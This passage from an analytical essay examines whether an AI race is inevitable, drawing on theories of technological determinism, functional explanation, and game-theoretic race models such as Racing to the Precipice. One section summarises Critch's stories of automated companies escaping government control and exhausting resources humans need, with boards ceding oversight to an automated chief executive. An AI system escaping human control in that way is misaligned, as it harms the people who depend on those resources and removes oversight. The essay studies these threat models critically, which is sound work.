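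They also neglect Heilbroner's distinction between discovering a machine and putting it to use. They list the wheel among the things that different civilisations developed independently, and Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians explain this by a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas carry cargo on their backs instead of pulling carts. Martin reports a similar finding by the historian Richard Bulliet, that social barriers in Islamic countries kept block printing, the harnessing of horses and wheeled transport out of mainstream use. Such cases count against the claim that there is often only one efficient solution to a problem and that societies will converge on it. They don't disprove a fixed order of inventions, because the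 wheel can still come before everything that depends on it.

Barnett and colleagues' example from AI has a different weakness. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and note that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later, which is meant to show that inventions follow soon after they become possible. But they base the estimate on the revenue of the chip maker Nvidia, so the date they give for when GPT-4 became possible depends partly on how much customers were spending, and would have been later if customers had bought fewer chips.

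Drago argues that choices of this kind sped up AI development. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, though secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began with money from donors who expected no return, and later released ChatGPT although most people there doubted that it would succeed. Drago concludes that general intelligence is now decades closer than it would have been without such choices. That estimate is hard to check, because another company might have taken the same steps a few years later. Even a delay of a few years would matter to an argument about whether safety work can keep up.

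### Nuclear power, nuclear weapons and human cloning

Anyone who claims that people cannot refuse a technology has to explain the ones they seem to have refused. Barnett and colleagues make exceptions for nuclear power, because it has good substitutes, and for human cloning, because it brings no quick advantage. They add that cloning became feasible only about a generation ago. They consider nuclear weapons a fairer test, since nothing else is comparably powerful, and note that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it.

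The argument about nuclear power is reasonable but limited. Drago's best reply is that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy was once too expensive to compete with fossil fuels, but governments and investors supported it because they worried about the climate, and it became competitive. So the lack of a substitute today doesn't show that there will never be one. Drago hopes AI tools that assist workers could become a substitute for systems that replace them. His case relied partly on how poor AI agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. He admits he cannot guarantee success.

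Nuclear weapons support Barnett and colleagues on one point. Once physicists understood fission, some government was probably going to build a bomb. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, while others that could build them, such as Germany and Japan, do not. A defender of their view could say that these two have American protection as a substitute. Even so, alliances and treaties, as well as physics, have affected how many countries have the weapons and what governments do with them. No country has used one in war since 1945. If advanced AI followed this pattern, someone would build it, but that would not determine how many others did or how carefully they used it.

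Barnett and colleagues may be right that a generation without human cloning is little evidence of whether people will *ever* do it. But the AI race argument concerns a much shorter period. If governments and scientists could hold back an unsafe form of AI for as long as they have held back cloning, most people who make the argument would count that as a success. The main problem with the comparison is that AI, unlike cloning, offers a quick advantage to whoever builds it first.

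Drago also complains that the theory is unfalsifiable, because whenever people hold back a technology, its defenders can say that the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. Barnett and colleagues do sort their examples after the event, but they could fix this by naming in advance technologies that meet their condition and saying how soon they expect someone to develop them.

Their remaining examples concern attempts to stop something from spreading. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing, but could not contain Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption, and gave up within about five years. These are good reasons to doubt that a country could keep AI to itself, but weaker evidence about safety rules, because a rule that requires developers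 to test a system can work even if the system's design is not secret. Enforcing such a rule still requires finding the developers and making them comply, which gets harder as the technology spreads.

### A determinist who fears the result

Someone can accept much of the determinism in the Mechanize essay and reject its optimism. Keller thinks the way people produce things does a lot to determine what their society is like. Rice growing, for instance, needs irrigation that a large group must build and control, whereas wheat suits family farms. Countries rich in natural resources often have governments that care more about controlling those resources than about treating their citizens well. Keller fears AI will spread this pattern to other countries.

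Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream that runs down into a valley whatever barriers people put in its way. Keller replies that water also sits in mountain lakes and glaciers, sometimes for a very long time. The Amish have kept their way of life despite the incentives around them. Even when an outcome is certain, how it comes about can matter a great deal. Keller believes Britain was bound to lose its empire, but the United States broke away quickly, Canada and Australia gained their independence slowly and peacefully, and the end of British rule in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

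Keller does not conclude that people should try to stop AI, and opposes a unilateral American halt. Keller wants life-saving technologies such as self-driving cars to arrive sooner, and sees "decent odds on a good future" if liberal democracies control AI and pass sensible laws. But Keller objects to treating a decision to speed up as if it were not a decision. Going faster gives society less time to prepare, and Keller thinks that anyone who wants to go faster should argue that the benefits are worth it. Barnett and colleagues give that argument much less space than they give inevitability. They say that full automation could bring medical cures and great abundance, but they do not explain in their essay why people whose labour no one needs would receive a share.

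### What a fixed order leaves open

If Heilbroner and Barnett and colleagues are right that inventions come in a fixed order, that supports the race argument's premise that the capability will become available to someone. But the order does not determine when this will happen. If making a telescope requires a lens, the lens must come first, but the telescope could follow a year or a thousand years later.

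Barnett and colleagues accept this in effect, since they think people can still hasten automation. Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at a company that is trying to speed it up. Drago compares them to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring one about. The comparison is a little unfair to both, since people's willingness to work for an outcome can be part of what makes it inevitable.

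When a society develops its technologies can matter more than the order in which it develops them. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Spanish had steel weapons, guns and ocean-going ships, and the Aztecs did not. The Aztecs might eventually have developed all of these in much the same order, but the Spanish conquered them first. The example shows how badly a society can do by falling behind, so it is a reason to take the race seriously and doesn't favour delay. But that reason depends on the timing of inventions, which a fixed order does not determine.

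A fixed order of inventions also leaves room for choices about safeguards. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability is four years away and a reliable way to prevent its misuse is six years away. If developers delay the capability by three years, or researchers finish the safeguard three years early, the safeguard will come first. Neither change requires an invention to appear before its prerequisites. Drago makes a similar point about cyberattacks: "You do not require bigger arrows to build bigger shields." This is true of some safeguards, but others depend on the capability itself, because engineers cannot test a model that no one has built. Developers can still delay releasing such a system after building it, and anyone making the race argument has to show that competition will prevent this delay.

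The terms on which people use a technology vary even more. According to *technological inevitability* (2008), the historian Thomas Hughes found that the same electrical discoveries led to different power systems in different countries. The review of Smith's collection says Hughes also thought that large technological systems gain momentum as they grow, so society shapes them most while they are young and finds them harder to change later. If this is true of AI, rules about testing and liability will be easier to introduce before companies and public services have built their operations around it.

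Heilbroner's account of the market is the part of his essay closest to the race argument. In this account, once a technology exists, people see what they could gain from it and invest, so it spreads without anyone planning it. This explains why a useful technology spreads, but not why the *unsafe* version should win. A bank that would lose money if its AI system failed has a good reason to pay for one that developers have tested carefully. The untested version has the advantage when buyers cannot tell the two apart, or when the harm falls on people outside the sale and the law does not make the seller pay for it.

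## Explaining things by their benefits, and the objection that a mechanism is missing

Heilbroner explained that a machine's benefits lead to its spread because people see what they could gain and invest. Cohen's primacy thesis gives a functional explanation of economic structure, but leaves open who or what responds to the benefits. Jon Elster, who edited a series of books on Marxism with Cohen and Roemer, thought that social scientists hardly ever had good grounds for explaining things by their benefits.

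### Hearts and rituals

Biologists say that animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood. Natural selection explains how this can be true, even though it seems to put the effect before the cause. A mutation gave some ancestral animals a better way to move blood around, those animals left more offspring, and the offspring inherited the mutation. Animals today have hearts because circulating blood helped their ancestors reproduce.

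The sociologist Émile Durkheim similarly explained religious rituals by the social solidarity they promote. Even if rituals do bring people together, that doesn't explain why a society has them until someone shows how solidarity keeps the rituals going. The philosopher Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, compares this missing step to an empty box. In most social cases, no one has found anything that connects a practice's benefit to its survival.

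People can easily mistake a claim about effects for a functional explanation. Wright gave an example in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), his written replies to students in a seminar. "Eating breakfast helps children do better at school" is an ordinary causal claim. To give a functional explanation, someone would have to claim that children eat breakfast *because* it helps them at school, and show how doing well at school leads to eating breakfast.

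### Elster's five conditions

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster set out when a benefit Y to a group Z explains an institution or a pattern of behaviour X:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is good for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
5. Y keeps X going through a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

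Conditions 3 and 4 exclude ordinary planning. If villagers hold a ritual to bring people together, their intention explains the ritual. Most social explanations fail to meet condition 5.

An argument by the political scientist Morris Fiorina, which Russell Hardin fitted to Elster's scheme in 1980, comes close to meeting all five. It explains the growth of US federal agencies (X) by how that growth helps members of Congress (Z) win re-election (Y). Members help constituents who have trouble with an agency, and the constituents reward them with votes. This work takes time away from legislation and oversight, so members leave more decisions to the agencies. The agencies grow, more constituents have trouble with them, and members get more chances to help. Members who do little of this work are more likely to lose their seats.

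No one has to plan any of this. But the loop would keep running even if the members noticed it, so condition 4 seems stricter than necessary. Recognising an effect matters only if it changes what people try to do, and condition 3 already covers that.

Elster complained that social scientists usually assumed a feedback loop without describing one, and he directed this complaint at Marxists in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982). *Theory and Society* published the paper in volume 11, issue 4, with a reply by Cohen and four other responses.

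Elster gave more examples in a later essay, which Roemer included in his collection. Marx wrote that trade unions, "unconsciously to themselves", were becoming centres around which the working class could organise to overthrow capitalism. Elster thought Marx meant this to explain what unions did. But a revolution that has not happened cannot have kept the unions going. The account also doesn't explain why an individual worker would strike when he could let others strike and still enjoy the higher wages.

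Elster also thought that Marxists could find a benefit too easily. As one of Wright's students summarised the objection in the seminar notes, a Marxist can say that a government's action serves individual capitalists, the capitalist class as a whole, or capitalism's need to look legitimate. A tax cut, a limit on working hours and a prosecution for fraud would each fit one of these, so it is hard to imagine an action that would count against the theory. Marxists could also choose how far ahead to look. If a law hurt business now, they could say it would help in 20 years.

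Elster was more lenient towards biologists, because natural selection gives them a general reason to expect a feedback loop even when they haven't traced it. He doubted that social scientists have any comparable reason. Social conditions usually change faster than institutions can adapt, so institutions rarely reach the form that best suits their circumstances. In the 1982 paper he made an exception for competition between firms, which can work like natural selection when it drives out the unprofitable ones.

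### Cohen's consequence laws

Cohen agreed that something must connect a benefit to the thing it explains, but he denied that we need to know what it is before accepting the explanation. In his view, a functional explanation rests on a *consequence law*:

**If X would bring about Y, then X comes about.**

For example, the law might be that people move between classes more freely whenever this would make their society more prosperous. Under this law, people move more freely because their society is already one that mobility would enrich, so the future does not have to cause the past.

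Cohen thought researchers could test a consequence law without knowing how it works, by looking for "appropriately consonant and discrepant parallel instances". They would check whether mobility increases in societies it would enrich and stays low in societies it would not. If the pattern held widely enough, they would have good evidence that the benefit explains the mobility. Cohen compared this to saying that giraffes developed long necks because long necks helped them feed, which someone could be right about without knowing how the usefulness of long necks produced them.

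He was right that people can know why something happens before they know how. Doctors gave patients aspirin for pain for about 70 years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it acts. But doctors can test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others, while historians can only study the societies that have existed. A plausible benefit can also be the wrong explanation. Some biologists think that giraffes' long necks evolved mainly because males use them to fight.

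Cohen described four ways someone might later fill in the missing steps. Suppose that factories in an industry grow because large factories are cheaper to run.

- **Purposive:** Managers realise that large factories are cheaper and expand theirs.
- **Darwinian:** Managers don't know this. Some of them expand for prestige, and their lower costs let them drive smaller competitors out of business.
- **Lamarckian:** This takes its name from the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on changes they acquire during their lives. A factory slowly adapts as its workers struggle with their daily tasks, and they teach the new routines to those who replace them.
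- **Self-deceptive:** An owner expands because it pays, but sincerely believes that he is doing it to create jobs for the town.

In the Darwinian case, managers expanded their factories for reasons other than lower costs. The lower costs explain only why large factories came to dominate the industry.

### Why a true law can still mislead

By 1986 Elster found Cohen's proposal hard to fault in principle, but he still thought that a consequence law could be true without explaining anything. He adapted an example from the historian Paul Veyne. Poor people in ancient Greece and Rome tended to accept their rulers, and this was useful to the rulers. One might therefore propose the law that people resign themselves to being ruled whenever doing so would be useful to their rulers.

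Veyne instead argued that people who could see no way out of extreme inequality adjusted their beliefs to make it easier to bear. The inequality also made their resignation useful to the rulers, although they could have relied on force without it. The law therefore describes a *spurious correlation*, because inequality produced both the resignation and its benefit, and the benefit did not produce the resignation.

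Elster used a variation of the example to illustrate *pre-emption*, in which one cause acts before another can. In his version, rulers can persuade discontented subjects that their rule is just, and do so whenever necessary. The benefit to the rulers then guarantees that people accept them. But where people have already resigned themselves, the rulers never have to act, so the benefit does not explain why those people accept them.

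Elster acknowledged that ordinary causal claims face both problems. Researchers deal with these problems by describing more of the steps between cause and effect, and he had once thought that doing this would always turn a functional explanation into a causal one. He changed his mind after considering a fuller version of the mobility example. Suppose mobility makes a society prosperous by moving talented people into its ruling class. Prosperity makes the government look legitimate, so people try to improve their own position instead of rebelling. It also creates openings for them, and ambition and openings together produce more mobility. A researcher who learns only that prosperity brings legitimacy and openings has improved the explanation, but it is still functional because she doesn't yet know how they lead back to mobility. The explanation becomes fully causal once she traces the whole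 loop.

Elster's practical objections are stronger against Cohen's theory of history. Capitalism arose in Europe under particular conditions, and Elster thought it might be the only instance of the law that was supposed to explain it, so researchers may have no other cases to compare. It is also hard to say when capitalism first became the *best* structure for raising productivity, or when it will stop being the best. Researchers would probably learn more about why capitalism arose by studying what landlords, merchants and peasants did than by looking for a second case.

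Elster therefore proposed that Marxists use game theory more. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. He did not expect it to solve everything, as his discussion of labour-saving inventions shows. Some Marxists argued that inventions tend to save labour when wages rise because such inventions reduce the demand for workers and protect profits. But capital as a whole does not have "eyes that see and hands that move", so these Marxists still have to explain why individual firms would look for such inventions.

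The economist W. E. G. Salter pointed out in 1960 that higher wages alone do not explain why firms look for inventions that save labour. Firms would first replace workers with machines that already exist, and would then have no more reason to look for inventions that save labour than for ones that save capital. A firm that expects wages to *keep* rising does have a reason to prefer labour-saving inventions. But if every other firm invents them, wages may stop rising and this firm need not bother. Elster concluded that rational choice alone does not determine what the firms will do. He thought the explanation might be that managers simply focus more on whichever cost has just gone up.

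Cohen replied that game theory could help explain how classes fight, but not the long-term result, because in Marx's theory the growth of productive power decides the result. This describes Marx's theory accurately, but it doesn't answer Elster, who wanted to know how productive power could decide anything except through what people do.

### When many histories lead to the same result

Elster also assumed that an explanation gets better the closer it comes to the details of what happened. *In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism*, by the philosophers Jackson and Pettit (1992), rejects this assumption. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. A complete history would identify the molecules that broke the glass. But if those molecules had missed, others would have broken it soon afterwards, because the water was so hot. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the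 temperature a *program explanation*. The temperature ensures that some molecules will break the glass, just as a computer program ensures a result without being one of the electrical events that produce it.

Social facts can explain things in the same way. If theft rises after a factory closes, unemployment may have made it very likely that *someone* would steal, even though each theft has its own history. Someone who knew only the story of each theft might not realise that theft would have risen even if these particular thieves had found work.

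This is a good reason not to demand a complete history of every event, but we still have reason to ask for mechanisms. We trust the explanation of the flask because we know from physics what the other molecules would have done. To explain a rise in theft as a result of unemployment, we similarly need some idea of how people behave when they lose their jobs.

Pettit later used a related idea to defend functional explanation. He asks us to imagine a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball never touches the posts, so they do not explain why it has rolled straight so far, but they do explain why it would return to its path if something knocked it sideways. An institution's benefits might act like the posts. Golf clubs may have spread only because people enjoy golf. But if membership became much more expensive, some members would remember the useful business contacts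 they make there, and stay. In Pettit's terms, the benefit explains the clubs' *resilience*, even if it had nothing to do with their origin. He suggests that Cohen's consequence laws make sense if read this way.

Pettit's best example concerns criminal justice. Suppose a government reduces prison sentences. Sooner or later someone commits an appalling crime, the media report it, the public is outraged, and politicians who want to keep their seats call for harsher sentences. If he is right about each step, harsh sentences will keep coming back because they satisfy public outrage, regardless of why governments first introduced them.

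Pettit's explanation is convincing because he says who would restore the harsh sentences and why. He is more cautious when he can't do this. For example, some sociologists explain inequality by the need to attract people to important but unpleasant jobs. Pettit points out that even if everyone noticed these jobs going unfilled, no individual could bring inequality back. The explanation works only if something like a government would step in. So Pettit still needs a mechanism, but it can be one that has not yet had to operate.

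### Do safety policies persist because they ward off regulation?

A critic might say that AI companies' voluntary safety policies persist because they ward off regulation. Here X is the policies, Y is the absence of regulation, and Z is the companies.

Condition 1 requires the policies to make regulation less likely. Legislators might hold off on regulating for some other reason, such as fear of falling behind China, and a published policy might even make regulation more likely by giving them a text to turn into law. Condition 2 is easier to meet, since most companies would save money without regulation, although a careful company might want a law that restrains its less careful rivals.

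The claim probably fails conditions 3 and 4. AI companies employ people to track legislation, and these people are likely to notice if a safety policy makes a new law less likely. If executives keep the policy for that reason, we can explain the policy by their purpose, as we would explain an advertising campaign. The critic's claim is then just as strong and easier to check, because executives who have a plan usually discuss it with someone. The explanation would hold even if the plan failed, since it depends only on what the executives expected.

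If no one intends the effect, the critic has to find a feedback loop. One loop is trivial, since the policies would stop being voluntary if legislators required them by law. This explains why the policies are voluntary rather than compulsory, but not why companies have them at all. A more serious difficulty is that even companies with no safety policy benefit from the absence of regulation. Each company could therefore drop its own policy and rely on the others, unless it was so prominent that legislators would notice.

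Cohen's four ways of filling in a law suggest what the critic could look for:

| Type | How warding off regulation could sustain the policies | What would support it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purposive | Executives keep the policies to persuade legislators that no law is needed | Internal messages and lobbying plans that say so |
| Darwinian | Regulators restrict companies without policies, and these companies shrink or close | More failures among companies without policies, for this reason |
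| Lamarckian | Staff revise the policies a little after each official complaint and train new staff to follow them | A series of small changes that follow complaints, with no overall plan |
| Self-deceptive | Executives sincerely believe that they care about safety, but care less when the threat of regulation recedes | Commitments that weaken when a bill fails, with no change in the executives' stated beliefs |

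The critic could also make Pettit's more modest claim. Perhaps executives keep the policies out of conviction or habit. If someone proposed dropping them to save money, the company's lawyers might warn that this would provoke legislators, and the policies would survive. The threat of regulation would explain why the policies are hard to get rid of, but not why the company adopted them.

### Which AI claims have this form

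Some writers on AI explain outcomes in ways that resemble functional or program explanation. The AI researcher Critch comes close to both in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front.

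Critch's main example is a set of stories about a "production web" of automated companies. In one story, AI replaces managers first. In another it replaces engineers first, and in a third the banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind. In each, automated companies outcompete the rest, trade mostly with one another, escape government control and eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch attributes this common ending to competitive pressure, which he describes as a "control loop" that favours faster production whatever the details. He counts AI companies' race to the bottom on safety as another such process, because a company that tries to keep its standards falls behind.

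This isn't quite a functional explanation, because Critch does not explain the process by a benefit to anyone. It could still be a consequence explanation, a broader category in which the effect that sustains something need not be a benefit. In a separate 1982 article, Cohen imagined an air force whose suicide flights inspire reckless young people to enlist, which supplies pilots for more suicide flights, so the practice continues even if it benefits nobody.

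Critch's essay is also open to Elster's complaint. He wrote the stories himself and gave them all the same ending, so they illustrate what a robust process would be like but do not show that competition between real companies is one. In the discussion that followed, he described a more specific mechanism. A company's board finds that regular meetings with its automated chief executive slow the company down, so the board tells the system to consult it less. Every board would prefer that they all stopped doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. This mechanism makes the argument clearer and easier to dispute, since we can ask whether boards would give up control so readily, or why they could not agree. It also makes the argument depend on what each board expects to gain and lose.

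Some critics of the AI industry rely on functional explanation more directly. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes five "decoys" that draw attention away from how AI companies and their financiers gain wealth and power. The decoys are debates about what AI is, whether it is inevitable, how disruptive it will be, how to make it safe and how to regulate it. The paper says people in the industry created some decoys deliberately, while others arose "organically", often from the work of well-meaning critics.

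Intention explains the deliberate decoys, so the evidence for them should be about what people in the industry planned. Explaining the others requires a feedback loop. Vertesi and colleagues make a clearly functional claim about the meaning of "AI", which they think people cannot settle "because maintaining the conceptual ambiguity of AI serves the interests of AI brokers", meaning the industry's companies, famous figures and machinery. They also describe part of a loop. In 2023, funders were afraid of being left behind, so many entrepreneurs, academics and civil society groups had to present their work as relevant to AI to get money, which was easier because the term was vague.

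This may well explain why so many people use the term loosely. But applicants would have the same reason to do so even if AI companies gained nothing from it, so the loop does not show that the companies' interests explain the ambiguity. A simpler possibility, similar to Veyne's account of resignation, is that AI's rapid change both makes it hard to define and makes the companies that build it rich.

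The claim that talk of AI risk persists because it serves the industry needs the same scrutiny. Warnings might help companies by making their products seem powerful, but they also lead people to call for regulation, so it isn't obvious that the industry gains overall. If it does, the critic still has to show how the gain keeps people issuing warnings. One plausible mechanism is that companies fund research on risk, but this doesn't explain warnings from people who don't receive their money. Even a complete explanation of why the warnings persist would not show that they are wrong, just as warnings about fires are not false because they benefit companies that sell smoke alarms.

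Most versions of the race argument do not have this form. They describe what developers give up for safety and what rivals will do, and infer how leaders will respond. The sentence "companies release early because early release helps them compete" can be read either way. Wright's replies to his students distinguish explaining something by its *anticipated* effects from explaining it by its *actual* effects. If executives release a system early because they expect to lose customers by waiting, their expectation explains the decision, even if the customers would have waited. Elster's main objection does not apply, because the executives' reasons supply the mechanism.

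The objection does apply if someone says that early release will prevail whatever executives expect or want. That claim depends on what happens to companies that wait, so whoever makes it has to show that those companies lose customers, money or staff, and that less careful companies take their place.

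## Competition between firms that choose rationally

Elster wanted Marxists to explain outcomes by what people have reason to do, as Marx himself sometimes had. In *Capital Volume One*, for example, Marx explained why producers keep adopting cheaper methods, and his explanation requires only that owners want profit and customers prefer lower prices. Economists and philosophers have since used similar reasoning to build mathematical models of AI races.

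### A cheaper method and the rivals who copy it

Marx imagined a trade in which a workshop makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day and sells them for a shilling (12 pence) each. Materials and wear on tools cost sixpence an article, and wages cost five shillings a day. One owner then finds a way to make 24 articles a day with the same workers. He needs twice as many buyers, so he cuts his price to tenpence.

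| | Price | Daily sales | Materials and tools | Wages | Left for the owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone uses the old method | 12d | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The first owner to use the new method | 10d | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival who keeps the old method and matches the price | 10d | 10s | 6s | 5s | −1s |
| Everyone uses the new method | 9d | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

Marx worked out the first two rows, and the rival's loss follows from his figures. An owner who keeps the old method loses a shilling a day, so he has a good reason to copy the new one. Marx said that the extra profit vanishes once every owner uses the new method, which leaves each of them back where he started.

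Marx called these pressures the "coercive laws of competition", and wrote that they reach the individual capitalist as "the directing motives of his operations". Elster's complaint about missing mechanisms doesn't apply here, because the owners' reasons connect the incentive to the outcome. Marx also distinguished those reasons from their wider effects. Cheaper shirts, for example, reduce the wage workers need to live on, which eventually benefits capitalists in general, but he noted that a shirt maker need not be aiming at this.

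In the race argument, skipping safety work takes the place of the cheaper method. The first developer to skip it gains an advantage, which disappears when the others follow. But competition in Marx's example gives customers cheaper goods, whereas the race increases the risk of disaster for everyone, including the developers. Developers also know less about their situation than Marx's owner, who can see from his accounts that he is losing a shilling a day. A developer has to guess how much it would lose from a six-month delay.

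The pressure also depends on how much of the market the innovator can supply. In a trade with hundreds of workshops, one owner could sell all 24 articles at tenpence while most of the others went on charging a shilling.

### How much safety a racing team would choose

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has these rules:

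- There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, because precautions slow a team down.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number *e*, which runs from 0 to 1, is the teams' "enmity".

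The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team with no skill that takes no precautions ties with a team of the greatest possible skill that takes every precaution. If μ is 10, skill matters much more, and skipping precautions gains a team little.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In their simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, and one considers lowering its own level by a tiny amount ε.

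1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning is worth *s* to it, and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so winning instead of losing gains it *se*.
3. Its expected gain is therefore ε*se*/μ.
4. It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Its expected loss is ε/*n*.
5. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives ***s* = μ/(*ne*)**.

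In the paper's formula, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of μ/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1, so teams choose complete safety whenever μ is at least *ne*. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which makes the risk of disaster 50%, and five teams choose 0.2, which makes it 80%. If *e* falls to 0.5 and μ stays at 1, two teams choose complete safety.

Racing leaves even the teams themselves worse off. With two teams and *e* = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, but each would have 0.5 if both chose complete safety. But a team that switched to complete safety alone would win only one race in eight, reducing its expected payoff to 0.125.

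"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name for *e*, which is the loss from a rival's success divided by the loss from a disaster. If a team rates victory at 10, defeat at −10 and disaster at −90, its *e* is 0.2, because defeat is 20 points worse than victory and disaster is 100 points worse. At that level, even five teams would choose complete safety. Teams can therefore be careful without liking each other, as long as they fear disaster much more than defeat.

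This encouraging result depends on the teams' ignorance. Armstrong and colleagues also gave formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, the risks of disaster are as follows:

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
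| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, because it is unlikely to win otherwise. If every team's capabilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers effectively didn't know their own capabilities, since no one knew how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. Companies can now compare their models with their rivals' on public tests, so the lower rows of the table probably describe them better.

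Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but not always. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 10 and *e* is 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found a more consistent effect in a model where firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Above a critical market size, firms race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off.

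### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, some team always builds the AI. People who say that competition forces unsafe AI are often thinking instead of the choice whether to build it at all, which they tend to call a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if neither does.

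*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race may be a *stag hunt* instead. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other will, and to hunt a rabbit otherwise.

The post assumes that a disaster would be equally bad for both developers, whoever caused it. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, and the loser loses as much as the winner gains. Suppose that victory is worth 10, defeat −10 and disaster −90, and that nothing changes if neither builds. One developer's expected payoffs then depend on how likely the winner's AI is to cause a disaster:

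| What the two developers do | 5% risk of disaster | 20% risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| You build and your rival pauses | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| You pause and your rival builds | −14 | −26 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

At a 5% risk of disaster, a firm does better by building whatever its rival does, but at 20% it does better by building only if the rival is building too. The threshold is *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the gain from victory and *D* is the size of the loss from disaster. It is 10% with these figures, but would be 50% if *D* equalled *W* and 1% if *D* were 99 times *W*.

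A developer who expects to die in the same disaster as everyone else may not face a dilemma. The post makes this argument in reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had claimed that deterrence cannot work for AI unless the risk of doom is "well north of 50%". This answers him well because he had treated the loss from disaster as no larger than the gain from victory.

But a stag hunt can still end in a race. With a 20% risk, a developer should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to pause. If defeat were worth −50 instead of −10, the developer would need to be about 71% confident that its rival would pause. The post is right that a worse defeat never turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes pausing harder to justify to a nervous government.

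The two developers may also disagree about the risk. Suppose each thinks a disaster is 5% likely if it wins and 20% likely if its rival does. Building while the rival pauses then looks worth 5 points to each, so they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. This can easily happen when developers think they are more careful than their rivals. A commenter on the post raised the further difficulty that a leader might expect AI to cure ageing, in which case pausing could mean dying of old age.

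In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument about the United States and China, and call the stag hunt a "trust dilemma". They start from two assumptions that people use to justify a race: superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and want to survive. They argue that a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. Rivals who foresaw the military advantage might attack the project before it was finished. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the system might have too much power for democracy to survive.

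This is a strong reply to anyone who holds both assumptions, but it is weaker against a company that competes for customers and thinks disaster unlikely. Katzke and Futerman also expect that states could verify an agreement, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That looks doubtful now that the companies with the most advanced systems also sell AI to the public.

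### When a shared disaster deters

Two recent models seem to give opposite results about a disaster that would harm everyone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that a large enough risk can make cooperation stable. In their model, two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. The first to develop it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while its rival accelerates develops AGI first with probability *x*, less than one half.

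A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1 and in a stag hunt if *c* is 3.

If the rival has already accelerated, however, both countries will suffer *c* anyway. A country then gains 2 by accelerating and suffers no additional harm, so it should accelerate no matter how large *c* is. This follows from the assumption that a second country's acceleration adds nothing to the danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the countries' strategies.

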